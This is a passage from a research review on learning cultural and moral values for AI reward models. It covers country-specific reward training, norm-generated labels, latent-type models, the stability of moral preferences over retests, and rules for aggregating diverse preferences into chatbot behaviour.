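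SCPO is only slightly more accurate than ordinary training on all of a country's labels. The average gain is 0.6 points, or 1.3 with tuning. The abstract's figure of up to 7 points matches the result for Mexico. With Tülu 3, a larger reward model, weighting alone reached 63.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 for ordinary training and 62.6 for no training. Filtering and weighting together reduced accuracy to 61.4 per cent.

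The results for single countries may also depend on very few people. The study included countries with more than 20 participants and set aside 15 per cent of the participants for testing, so a country with 30 would have only four or five in the test. Still, the choice of pairs mattered in the OpenAssistant experiments, where the pairs that SCPO selected gave an average of 63.7 per cent and a random selection of the same size gave 60.3.

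In the examples the researchers examined, the labels SCPO emphasised often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation. The researchers regard these as cultural preferences about communication. SCPO may therefore identify what is distinctive about Chilean labels without revealing much about Chilean moral judgements.

Survey answers come closer to a test of values. The researchers used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions on global issues and people's answers from different countries. They had each reward model score the possible answers, then compared the scores with the country's actual answers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SCPO raised the result from about 83 to about 92 for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and lowered it slightly for Australia. The researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there on PRISM. The comparison also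 doesn't show how closely a model given ordinary training on a country's labels would have matched the survey answers.

The three countries that improved ended within a point of each other, which may mean that training changed the scores in a general way, not one specific to each country. If training narrowed the gaps between scores, for example, the predicted answers would resemble those of any divided population, as may have happened in Elle's comparison with American survey answers. Comparing the Chilean reward model with Canadian answers could test this. If the model fitted them as well as it fits Chilean answers, it would have learned little that is specific to Chile.

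### Labels made from written norms

Where community labels are scarce, developers can generate labels from descriptions of a culture. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 1,636 cultural norms from three existing collections, and other language models to turn them into 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures. Each question describes someone deciding what to do in a social situation and hints at the relevant norm without stating it. One model tried to answer without seeing the norm, another checked whether the scenario contained enough clues or gave the norm away, and others rewrote faulty questions.

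Yuan and colleagues then collected answers from many language models. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the norm and had it score how appropriate each answer was from 1 to 5. For each scenario, they paired answers with different scores and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. They trained two conventional reward models on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The larger of the two models chose the best of 16 answers to each of 222 test questions. Its choices averaged 3.92 points, compared with 3.60 for random choices and 3.83 for the best general reward model, which is more than 17 times as large. On CultureForest, another benchmark, its choices scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random choices. All seven general reward models did slightly worse than random on CultureForest, so what they had learned about good answers did not help them choose culturally appropriate ones.

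The CRISP reward model also worked fairly well for training chatbots, raising a small Qwen model's score on the 222 questions from 3.27 to 3.69. A general reward model raised that score to 3.52 but cut the model's CultureForest score from 56.2 to 24.0. Training a larger Qwen model with CRISP improved its score on the 222 questions but made no difference on CultureForest.

None of this shows that CRISP recovers a community's values from its members' comparisons, because no community members made the comparisons. Yuan and colleagues compared the evaluator with human annotators on a set of answers, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 between the evaluator and the annotators and 0.70 among the annotators. This agreement supports using the evaluator to judge whether an answer follows a norm, but it doesn't show whether people in the culture endorse the norm or how many reject it.

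The labels also contain no disagreement within a culture, because one evaluator applies one norm to each scenario. Like Think-as-Locals, the method requires someone to decide what counts as correct before training starts. A reward model trained this way can be useful for questions about gifts or greetings, but on abortion or divorce it would learn whatever position the written norm takes.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

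Annotators in one country may belong to several moral camps, and people in different countries may belong to the same one. A mixture model assumes that there are $K$ types of annotator, each with its own reward function, and infers the types from patterns in the labels. For an annotator who has made several choices, it gives the probability

$$P(\text{labels}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(x_j,y_{c,j}) - r_k(x_j,y_{r,j})\big)$$

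where $\pi_k$ is the share of type $k$ in the population and the product runs over the annotator's choices.

Suppose that half of annotators are devout and choose a faith response 80 per cent of the time, while the rest are secular and choose it 30 per cent of the time. An annotator who chooses it in three out of three comparisons has about a 95 per cent chance of being devout, but one who chooses it in two out of three has only a 67 per cent chance. The mixture model predicts that the second annotator has about a 64 per cent chance of choosing the faith response next time.

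In practice, the 80 and 30 per cent are also unknown. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess and calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type. It then re-estimates each type's reward function, weighting each annotator by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A bad first guess can lead to a bad solution, so researchers normally try several starting guesses.

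Researchers also have to choose the number of types and work out what each one means. The algorithm groups people by whatever best explains their choices, so if annotators differ more about answer length than about religion, a model with two types may separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones.

Other methods replace the fixed types with a continuous description of each person. In Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, one neural network reads a few of an annotator's labelled comparisons and summarises them as a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model receives $z$ along with the prompt and the response. Training maximises

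$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[\sum_j \log\sigma\big(r(x_j,y_{c,j},z)-r(x_j,y_{r,j},z)\big)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\text{labels})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is higher when the reward model predicts the annotator's choices well. The second keeps the summaries close to a common distribution $p(z)$, so that a few labels don't produce an extreme summary of someone. A new annotator needs to supply only a few comparisons, and the developers don't have to retrain the reward model. A related method, PAL, describes each person as a blend of several learned prototypes.

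The numbers in $z$ have no built-in meaning. Two training runs can assign people different numbers and still make the same predictions, so a gap between Indian and Brazilian annotators on one number does not measure, say, traditional values. To interpret the gap, researchers would have to check which responses the reward model scores differently when it is given one group's summaries instead of the other's.

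There is also little evidence that these methods recover moral differences. As *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* points out, researchers have tested them largely on artificial preferences or on choices between images. For example, Variational Preference Learning was evaluated on an artificial dataset about pets, and PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of image preferences. These tests also report average accuracy across individual users, which can be high even if the model serves one population badly.

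### Hierarchical logit models

A hierarchical logit model combines individual and group estimates without needing a large neural network. It gives each annotator $i$ a set of weights $w_i$ on features of the responses, and assumes that the weights vary around the average of the annotator's group:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma(w_i \cdot \Delta V), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_g, \Sigma_g)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the difference between the responses on those features, $\mu_g$ is the group's average, and $\Sigma_g$ describes how much its members vary. The model relies more on the group when it has little information about a person.

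For example, suppose that faith responses have an average lead of 0.2 in some country, with a standard deviation of 1 across annotators. If an annotator chooses the faith response in four of five similar comparisons, her choices alone suggest a lead of 1.39. Five choices are weak evidence, so the model estimates about 0.78. If she had chosen the faith response in 40 of 50, the estimate would be about 1.26.

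This approach is well established in marketing research, where each customer typically makes only a few choices. It also gives a range of plausible values for every estimate, which would help researchers judge whether two countries really differ. But the bell-shaped distribution can mislead when a country contains two opposed camps, because the estimated average would fall between them and may describe hardly anyone. Researchers also have to specify the features in advance, and any value they leave out will affect the weights on the others.

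### AllotNet's planted population

Nowak combines a mixture model with named ethical criteria in AllotNet, his model of how people would allocate scarce aid. It scores an option $a$ for a given participant as

$$u_a = \sum_{k=1}^{8} g_k\,(x_a \cdot B_k) + \text{a small correction}$$

The list $x_a$ describes the option on 15 features, including the seven ethical criteria and the kind of people who would receive the aid. Each $B_k$ is a profile of weights on those features. The shares $g_k$ add up to one and determine how much each profile counts for the participant. A small neural network calculates the shares from information such as the participant's country, language and response times. Another small network calculates the correction, which allows for effects that simple weights can't capture.

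Nowak tested whether AllotNet can recover moral types by simulating a population with eight known types. Each type had its own weights on the criteria, level of randomness in its choices, and habits, such as how often its members skipped a question. He divided the population into five regions with different mixes of types, and added biases such as favouring one's own group. He withheld each member's type from the training program.

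AllotNet recovered the order of the criteria exactly for the population as a whole and nearly exactly for every region. Nowak's simulation also included two regional differences in how much a criterion mattered. AllotNet got the direction of both right but overestimated the size of one. It also attributed most of the bias towards people's own group to one of the eight profiles, which fits the simulation, where a minority held most of that bias.

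Assigning individuals to types worked less well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.671. This index measures how often the recovered groups and the true types match on whether two participants belong together, corrected for chance. If each recovered group is named after its most common true type, 83.5 per cent of participants are in a group with the right name. Most of the errors involved two pairs of types. Overall averages can still be accurate when one participant in six is in the wrong group, because some of the errors cancel out.

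Even this partial success may be due in some part to survey habits rather than values. The network that assigns people to profiles receives data on how quickly they answered, how many questions they skipped and how confident they said they were, but not on which options they chose. Nowak had given the planted types different habits in these respects, so the network could have distinguished some types partly by those habits. Those clues will be missing if real people with different moral views answer at similar speeds and skip questions equally often.

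### Why success on simulated people is not enough

A parameter-recovery test like Nowak's is useful mainly for ruling out methods. If a model can't find values that researchers planted, under conditions that suit the model, there's no reason to trust it with real people. Passing shows that the software works and that the planted values were recoverable from that amount of data. Nowak likewise says that none of his results is a finding about people.

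The simulated people also reason the way AllotNet assumes. They add up weighted criteria, and they come in eight types, matching its eight profiles. A real participant might instead hold that a child must never be left behind, whatever the harm to others. AllotNet could represent this view with a very large weight on some criterion and predict her choices well in ordinary dilemmas, but it would predict wrongly when the harm to others became large enough to outweigh the child.

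The simulated people also have no beliefs of their own about the situation. Suppose that participants in two countries care equally about the poorest families, but those in one country expect corrupt officials to steal aid sent to remote villages. They would choose differently, and AllotNet would estimate different criteria weights for the two countries. A more demanding simulation would give the two countries these different beliefs but identical values, and check whether the model wrongly finds a difference in values.

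Researchers also decide how each option scores on the seven criteria, and participants don't see those scores while they choose. If people in some culture see a dilemma as a matter of family honour and honour is not among the criteria, their choices will still produce weights for the seven criteria, even though they chose on the basis of honour. In the planned study, participants answer from an assigned role, so a choice may reflect what someone thinks the role requires.

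The shortage of data is another obstacle. Nowak expects several thousand comparisons for each stratum of the real sample, tens of thousands of times fewer than in the simulation. He cites a guideline of at least 50 observations for each weight in a neural network that models choices. By that standard, the correction in AllotNet, which has 2,353 weights, would need about 118,000 choices, or roughly 4,400 sessions of 27 dilemmas. He therefore plans to compare AllotNet with a hierarchical logit model, which is better suited to small samples. The planted types may also have been easier to tell apart than real ones. Outsiders can't yet check this because the details of the types are secret until 2030, to keep future participants from learning how the study scores their answers.

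So far, the study's website has recorded 206 responses from 12 people who tried it before launch, and Nowak excludes these responses as test traffic. Once he has real choices, he can check how well the model predicts new ones, but he can't check how well it predicts the values behind them.

### Values as separate objectives

Researchers can also collect a label for each value, rather than inferring how much each value matters from overall preferences alone. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask which of two courses of action someone prefers overall and which is better by the standard of each value. In the grief example, an annotator would say which response she preferred, which showed more respect for tradition and which showed more kindness.

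From these labels, their algorithm learns one scoring function for each value, shared by the whole society, and several sets of weights that represent different groups. The score of an action $\tau$ for group $l$ is

$$R_l(\tau) = \sum_i w_{l,i}\, R_i(\tau), \qquad \sum_i w_{l,i} = 1$$

where $R_i$ measures how well the action serves value $i$. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences, updates the scoring functions and weights, and repeats. It also trains a policy for each group, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and asks for further labels on actions that these policies would take.

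When responses that express more faith also tend to be warmer, the extra labels at least show how much of each value annotators see in each response. Researchers would still need some responses that are strong on one value and weak on the other to estimate how much weight annotators give each value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated people. In one environment, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The researchers simulated 15 people, who had five sets of weights on these values among them. The algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, and it predicted about 97 per cent of the people's overall preferences on new comparisons. In the other environment, driving a car involves balancing reaching the destination against safety and comfort. The researchers simulated 28 people with 14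 sets of weights. The algorithm found only four to six groups but still predicted about 91 per cent of preferences.

The car results show that good prediction doesn't require recovering every group. Missing some groups may be harmless, since the algorithm is designed to favour fewer, more distinct groups and similar weights usually lead to similar choices. But a small community with unusual values could be merged into a larger group with little effect on average accuracy.

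The method also assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. People from different cultures may disagree about the meaning itself. For example, two people may both give great weight to caring for their parents, while one sees a good care home as a way of doing that and the other sees it as abandonment. The algorithm measures how well its shared scoring functions match individual labels, so a low score could reveal the problem, but the algorithm has no separate scoring functions for different cultures.

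Labeling each value is also expensive, because with the ten Schwartz values every comparison would need eleven labels. Re³Culture's ranked values give similar information, but it doesn't include choices between responses.

Researchers can also try to infer values from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to learn both what values mean in a setting and how much each person cares about them. They note that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. One of their two simulated tests, on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, is harder because the values are correlated. If the fastest road is usually also the most comfortable, a driver's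 route reveals little about whether she values speed or comfort.

An earlier study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), applied inverse reinforcement learning to the behavior of white and Latino adults in the United States. Participants played an online cooking game in which they could help another player at some disadvantage to themselves. The Latino participants helped more on average. Software agents trained on each group's play learned this difference and also showed it in a new situation that called for altruism.

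This study is rare evidence that an algorithm can learn a difference in moral behaviour between real groups. However, the participants were playing a game rather than comparing responses. Someone might help less in the game because she doesn't realise the other player is struggling. The agents also learned from each group's average behaviour, which hides differences between its members. The study shows that one group was more generous in the game, but the two groups may still agree about whether generosity is good.

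### Descriptions in words

Some methods produce sentences that people can read and dispute. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, summarises a preference dataset as a short list of principles. A language model looks at labelled pairs and suggests principles that might explain the choices, such as "select the response that is more concise". The algorithm groups similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the labels, and keeps the best. The researchers evaluate the list by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the original labels the model can reconstruct.

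"Inverse Constitutional AI" uses a language model to suggest a list of principles that can reconstruct a set of preference labels. The paper tests this method on artificial labels with known principles, on general preference data and on PRISM labels from different demographic groups. Developers can use it to produce a separate list for each group and compare the lists. But a list that reconstructs the labels may not contain the annotators' reasons. If traditional responses in a dataset are usually more formal, "prefer formal language" and "prefer respect for tradition" may reconstruct the labels equally well, and the language model may suggest only one of them.

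In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks the difference between two responses into a small number of features. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how strongly each one predicted the annotators' choices. The method first shows which features vary within a dataset, so it can reveal poor coverage in the candidate responses before anyone interprets the labels.

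Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what less transparent models could predict. Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while annotators for PRISM and for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data disliked them. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals. On Community Alignment, giving each annotator individual weights on the more subjective features improved predictions of their choices.

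These findings show that different sets of annotators reward different things, but they don't isolate the effect of culture, because the prompts and responses also differed between datasets. A joke that suits a Reddit thread may be out of place in a conversation about religion. The preferences for humour and informality are also closer to taste than to morality.

A written description of a group's values is easy to test. If the description is that Indian annotators favour deference to parents and American annotators favour independence, researchers can write new fact-matched pairs that differ only on that point and show them to new annotators in both countries. A description that came from differences in tone or topic would probably fail this test.

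The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | Data required | Output | Evidence of recovery | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models for known groups | Enough labels from each group | A score for each group | Small average gains in predicting general preferences on PRISM; better matches to survey answers in three of four countries | May learn shared preferences or style, or discard strong disagreement |
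| Reward models trained on written norms | Written norms and an automatic evaluator | A score for cultural appropriateness | Better choices in social scenarios, by the norms supplied | Presents one norm as the view of a whole culture |
| Mixtures and latent variables | Several labels from each annotator | Hidden types, or a numerical summary of each person | Mostly artificial preferences and choices between images | Types may reflect taste or habits and have no clear meaning |
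| Hierarchical logit | Labels linked to annotators, with features chosen in advance | Weights for people and groups, with uncertainty | Established in marketing; planned for AllotNet's real study | One average can hide opposed camps |
| Mixture with named criteria (AllotNet) | Choices scored on ethical criteria, plus details about participants | Readable weight profiles | Simulated people only; exact order of criteria, partial recovery of types | Real people may not reason as the model assumes |
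| Values as separate objectives | An overall label and one for each value | Scores for each value and weights for each group | Simulated people only; good predictions, but too few groups in one test | Assumes that cultures agree on what each value means |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded behaviour | A reward function | Simulations, and a game with real people from two ethnic groups | Different motives can explain the same behaviour |
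| Descriptions in words | Preference labels and a language model | Written principles or features | Predicts general preferences; differences between datasets, often in style | A description can fit the labels without being the reason for them |

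## Whether recovered judgements are reliable enough for training

Methods for recovering values treat each preference label as evidence of something lasting about the annotator. If she would choose differently next week, a model fitted to her labels may reproduce a passing mood. Even if her answers stayed the same, that would not show that developers should train a chatbot on them.

### Asking the same moral question twice

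In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make these pairs harder to recognise. In the second study, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity.

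The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide people. They measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient the participant chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable, and the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. The table shows the results for the 52 participants in the second study.

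| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient (%) | Average stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Easy 2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Easy 3 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Divisive 1 | 63.2 | 85.8 |
| Divisive 2 | 52.9 | 86.4 |
| Divisive 3 | 71.9 | 87.9 |

On the divisive pairs, participants departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. In the first study, with 19 participants, the figure was 10 per cent for the one pair divisive enough to count as controversial. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent, but no published figure for a single pair reaches 18.

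Two answers to the same question differ more often than this, because they differ whenever exactly one of them departs from the participant's usual choice. If a participant departs from her usual choice a fraction $m$ of the time, two of her answers differ with probability $2m(1-m)$. Averaging this over participants, using the published means and standard deviations, suggests that two answers to the same divisive question would differ about a fifth of the time. Participants varied widely. Some split their answers evenly on a pair, while five of the 52 never changed an answer on any repeated pair.

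Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason participants changed their answers. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the most evenly divided pair, for example. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that participant. Answers were less stable when the patients were close (the correlation was 0.43). Part of this correlation may arise because the weights were estimated partly from the same repeated answers. But it makes sense that people waver over close calls, and a participant who has no preference between two patients can pick either without changing her mind.

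Moral trade-offs are hard to learn from comparisons because people answer close calls least consistently, and close calls reveal much more than easy pairs. Everyone prefers the patient who would gain more years of life when nothing else counts against that choice, so easy pairs reveal little about how much a dependant matters relative to a year of life.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. This six-point gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to only one session. When the researchers simulated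 participants who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which should make them less noisy.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude that stability of 80 to 90 per cent may be enough for some purposes, but that nobody should use answers collected only once to set policy on matters as grave as kidney allocation. Their participants were mostly in the United States and had no stake in the outcome. Only 35 per cent of the people recruited for the second study answered everything, and those who persist for two weeks may be more careful than the average annotator. Results from other dilemmas are similar, though. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched sides on whether someone should sacrifice a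 few people to save others.

### Chatbot responses and the form of the question

Choices between chatbot responses may be less stable than choices between patients. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest in which ten people compared responses that used remembered details about a user, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may not be reversals. The margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 points, even if the comparisons are independent.

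Using more annotators gives a more precise average. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares judgements of written and spoken responses, found that moderately reliable audio ratings required three or four people per recording, and that good reliability cost about nine times as much as a single rating. But this kind of reliability depends on people agreeing. On a divisive moral question, annotators may never agree, even though each would give the same answer again.

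Cross-cultural retests of preference labels are rare, if any exist. Neither retest described above accounts for culture, so it is unknown whether annotators in Brazil and India, for instance, repeat their moral choices equally often.

Changing how annotators answer can also change which response they appear to prefer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate individual responses to general instructions from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The ratings and the direct comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6 per cent of 500 pairs.

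Most of the conflict between ratings and comparisons involved ties. In 45 per cent of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two produced opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent. The published examples also suggest that different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7 per cent agreement between one annotator's comparisons and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agree about 63 per cent of the time, so the conflict between them may be largely ordinary disagreement between people.

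Which reward model looked better still depended on whether people compared responses or rated them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, all from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses directly with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people rated each response separately, the improvements were 4.3 and 5 points respectively.

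Replacing annotators with language models doesn't avoid the problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that language models evaluating cover letters showed different apparent cultural preferences when they compared letters than when they rated them. The results also differed between scales with four, five and six points.

Opinions themselves may change too. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that views changed often, even from day to day. It gives no figures, so some of these changes may be the same wavering that Boerstler and colleagues measured. Averaging repeated answers removes random wavering, but if people have changed their minds, it mixes an old view with a new one.

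### What wavering does to a gap between groups

Suppose that each annotator has a definite preference between two responses but gives the opposite answer with probability $\varepsilon$. If a share $p$ of the group really prefers the first response, the expected share of labels in its favour is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 18 per cent of answers change on a retest, which is close to the estimate for the divisive kidney pairs. If 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another really prefer the first response, the labels would put those shares at 66 and 42 per cent, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 24. The majority preference in each group stays the same, but a study would need about 60 per cent more annotators to detect the smaller gap equally well.

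Researchers can correct for the shrinkage by asking the same questions again. If a share $d$ of answers changes, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $\sqrt{1-2d}$, which is 0.8 when $d$ is 0.18. Dividing the measured 24 points by 0.8 recovers the true gap of 30. Researchers who only want to compare groups could retest a random part of each sample, but those who want to know each individual's preferences have to retest everyone. Taking the majority of three answers would cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 and bring the measured gap to about 28 points, but would require three times as many answers.

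Wavering can also make groups that agree appear to differ. Suppose that 70 per cent of each group prefer the first response, but members of one group mistakenly choose the response they don't prefer 5 per cent of the time and members of the other 20 per cent, perhaps because they are reading in a second language. The first response would then receive 68 per cent of the first group's labels and 62 per cent of the second's. Researchers would have to retest both groups to discover this, and would find that 9.5 per cent of answers change in the first group and 32 per cent in the second.

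The correction assumes that everyone in a group wavers equally often, that nobody remembers earlier answers and that every annotator has a preference. The kidney study casts doubt on the first and last assumptions. An indifferent annotator has no true answer to recover, so the correction would credit her with a preference she doesn't hold. Retests also can't detect a bias that affects every answer in the same way. For example, an annotator who always chooses the longer response will give the same answers on a retest, even though her labels don't reflect her moral views.

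Labels can therefore be reliable enough for one use and not for another. A clear majority in a large sample will usually remain a majority even if participants waver this much. But in the most evenly divided kidney pair, 52.9 per cent of answers favoured one patient, and with only 52 participants the margin of error is about 11 points, even though they answered repeatedly. A developer who trained on that majority would be treating a near-tie as a rule.

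### Should developers train on these labels?

A chatbot trained without moral labels still isn't neutral, because it keeps whatever leaning its base language model has, such as the different rankings of "freedom" and "love" that Christian and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma. Company staff also write instructions and decide which answers count as harmful. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's written rules for its models, concedes that greater intelligence won't settle which ethical trade-offs a model should make. If someone's values will shape the answers anyway, labels from many countries at least give people outside the company some influence.

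Ignoring cultural differences in the labels is also a choice, because pooling all the labels averages those differences away and gives the largest group of annotators the most influence. Recording who gave each label at least lets the developer see whose preferences the reward model goes against.

One objection is that annotators choose too quickly for their answers to count as considered judgements. In the kidney study, the median answer to a divisive pair took six or seven seconds. An annotator might reject her own choice after talking to a patient or thinking through what would happen if every hospital followed it. The objection applies even when her answers are stable, because prejudice can also produce consistent answers.

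Developers could ask people which values should guide a model's responses, rather than have them make a quick choice between responses. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial in which 500 Americans did this for three divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion, and judged which values were wisest. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the result was fair even if others hadn't voted their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest. *New paper on aligning AI with human values* adds that people can inspect explicit values and trace unwanted behaviour back to them, which they can't do with an opaque reward function.

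Participants' satisfaction with a process doesn't prove that its conclusions are right or even stable, and a trial with Americans doesn't show that the approach works across cultures. Participants might also describe admirable values that have little effect on their choices. Still, readers can challenge a list of stated values, which is hard to do with thousands of unexplained clicks.

A deeper objection is that a community's view doesn't settle what is right. If most annotators in some country approved of refusing to hire women, their labels would be good evidence of opinion there, but not a reason for a chatbot to help employers do it. Hitzig and colleagues included a request in CoVal from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued. They warn that a response that scores higher on participants' criteria is not always better, because the criteria reflect the crowd's biases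 and may conflict with principles such as safety.

One reply is to limit what the labels are used for. Labels from Indian annotators may show how to discuss arranged marriage in a way Indian users find respectful, and a developer can use them for that without claiming they show whether arranged marriage is right. This reply works well for tone and for what a response should mention. It works less well when a user asks what she ought to do, because a chatbot trained to give the locally preferred answer is then giving moral advice based on what the majority prefers.

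A developer's own staff may also be wrong, so relying on them does not avoid the problem. The disagreement is partly about whether it is worse for a company to impose one moral mistake on everyone or for each community to receive its own.

Setting one target per country also creates a problem for minorities. If 70 per cent of a country's annotators favour a response, training can make the chatbot give that response almost every time, so the other 30 per cent rarely see the one they prefer. The minority may be a religious group, a region or young people, and Yao and colleagues' questionnaires suggest that such groups can differ substantially within one country. Developers could train on individual preferences instead, but they would need much more data about each person. They could also avoid choosing a single response, at least on questions where the labels show a lasting split.

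### One response for everyone

A developer who wants one default answer has to choose a rule for combining people's preferences. Standard training implicitly uses one, since a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by something close to a Borda count. Other rules can favour different responses even when the labels are perfectly reliable.

Suppose two thirds of users are devout and one third are secular. The faith response to a bereaved person is acceptable to 90 per cent of devout users and 20 per cent of secular users. A response that first asks whether faith is a source of comfort is acceptable to 65 per cent of devout users and 60 per cent of secular users. The faith response has higher overall approval, at about 67 per cent against 63. But if the rule is to maximise approval in the less satisfied group, the response that asks about faith wins by 60 per cent to 20.

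Some of OpenAI's grant teams looked for proposals of the second kind. The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines that each had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, including on vaccine information. But every session included a small group who thought it wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting gave results this group strongly opposed. Another team, Inclusive.AI, let people spread voting tokens over several statements to show how strongly they felt. OpenAI reports that people saw methods as fairer and more democratic when those methods recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

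A rule that protects the least satisfied group depends on how the groups are defined. Agreement between American political parties may hide the objections of a religious minority with members in all of them. Dividing people into many small groups makes this less likely, but it also makes the estimate for each group less certain, so the lowest approval rate may be due to chance in who was sampled.

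### Adapting the response to the user

Giving different communities different responses avoids some of these compromises. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another prefer the first response. If the groups are equally large, giving everyone the first response suits 55 per cent of people, while giving each group its majority's choice suits 65 per cent. Measured from the labels, these figures would be 54 and 62 per cent, so wavering makes adaptation look slightly less useful than it is.

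Even with perfect information, 35 per cent of people in this example would get the response they don't prefer. The developer also has to know which community a user belongs to. Someone writing from Santiago may be a foreign student, and someone with a Chilean background may have left a religious family whose views she rejects. She could reasonably resent a chatbot that assumed she shared them.

Users can instead choose for themselves. OpenAI's rules let users and business customers change many defaults, including a response's tone, depth and even point of view, within safety limits. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on an explicit instruction. OpenAI doesn't need to know what Chileans value to offer these choices. But most people may never change a default, so OpenAI still has to decide what the default should be.

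### Presenting several views

On a contested question, a chatbot could also set out the main positions and the reasons for them. The developer then only needs to know which positions enough people hold to justify including them, not which side has 52 per cent support. One of the grant teams, Generative Social Choice, designed a method that selects a few statements to represent the range of opinion in a group.

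Wavering can also make a position seem more widely held than it is. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, a position that nobody holds still receives 10 per cent of the labels in a two-way comparison, and one held by 5 per cent of people receives 14 per cent. A developer who included every position with at least 10 per cent of the labels could therefore present moral views that nobody holds. Retesting the same people would help distinguish a small but committed minority from occasional mistakes.

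CoVal's participants wanted balance on some subjects, such as universal basic income, but not always on others. For the request about avoiding female job applicants, one criterion was that the response should clearly object to discrimination on moral grounds, while another was that it should stay neutral in tone and not scold the user. Each of these criteria may have come from a single participant, so they illustrate the range of views but don't show how common each one was.

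Presenting several views is not neutral either, because someone has to decide which questions are open, which positions appear first and how much space each gets. A devout user may object to seeing her religion's teaching presented as one option among four, and a user who has to decide something tonight may want advice instead of a survey of opinion.

### Written rules informed by the public

Developers can also use people's choices to revise written rules, without training directly on the labels. OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people in February 2025, and in August it published the results of a study of similar size in *Collective alignment* (2025). That study supplied CoVal's prompts. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. The researchers then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

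People agreed with the language model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure depends on how the model interpreted some vague rules, and earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges both problems.

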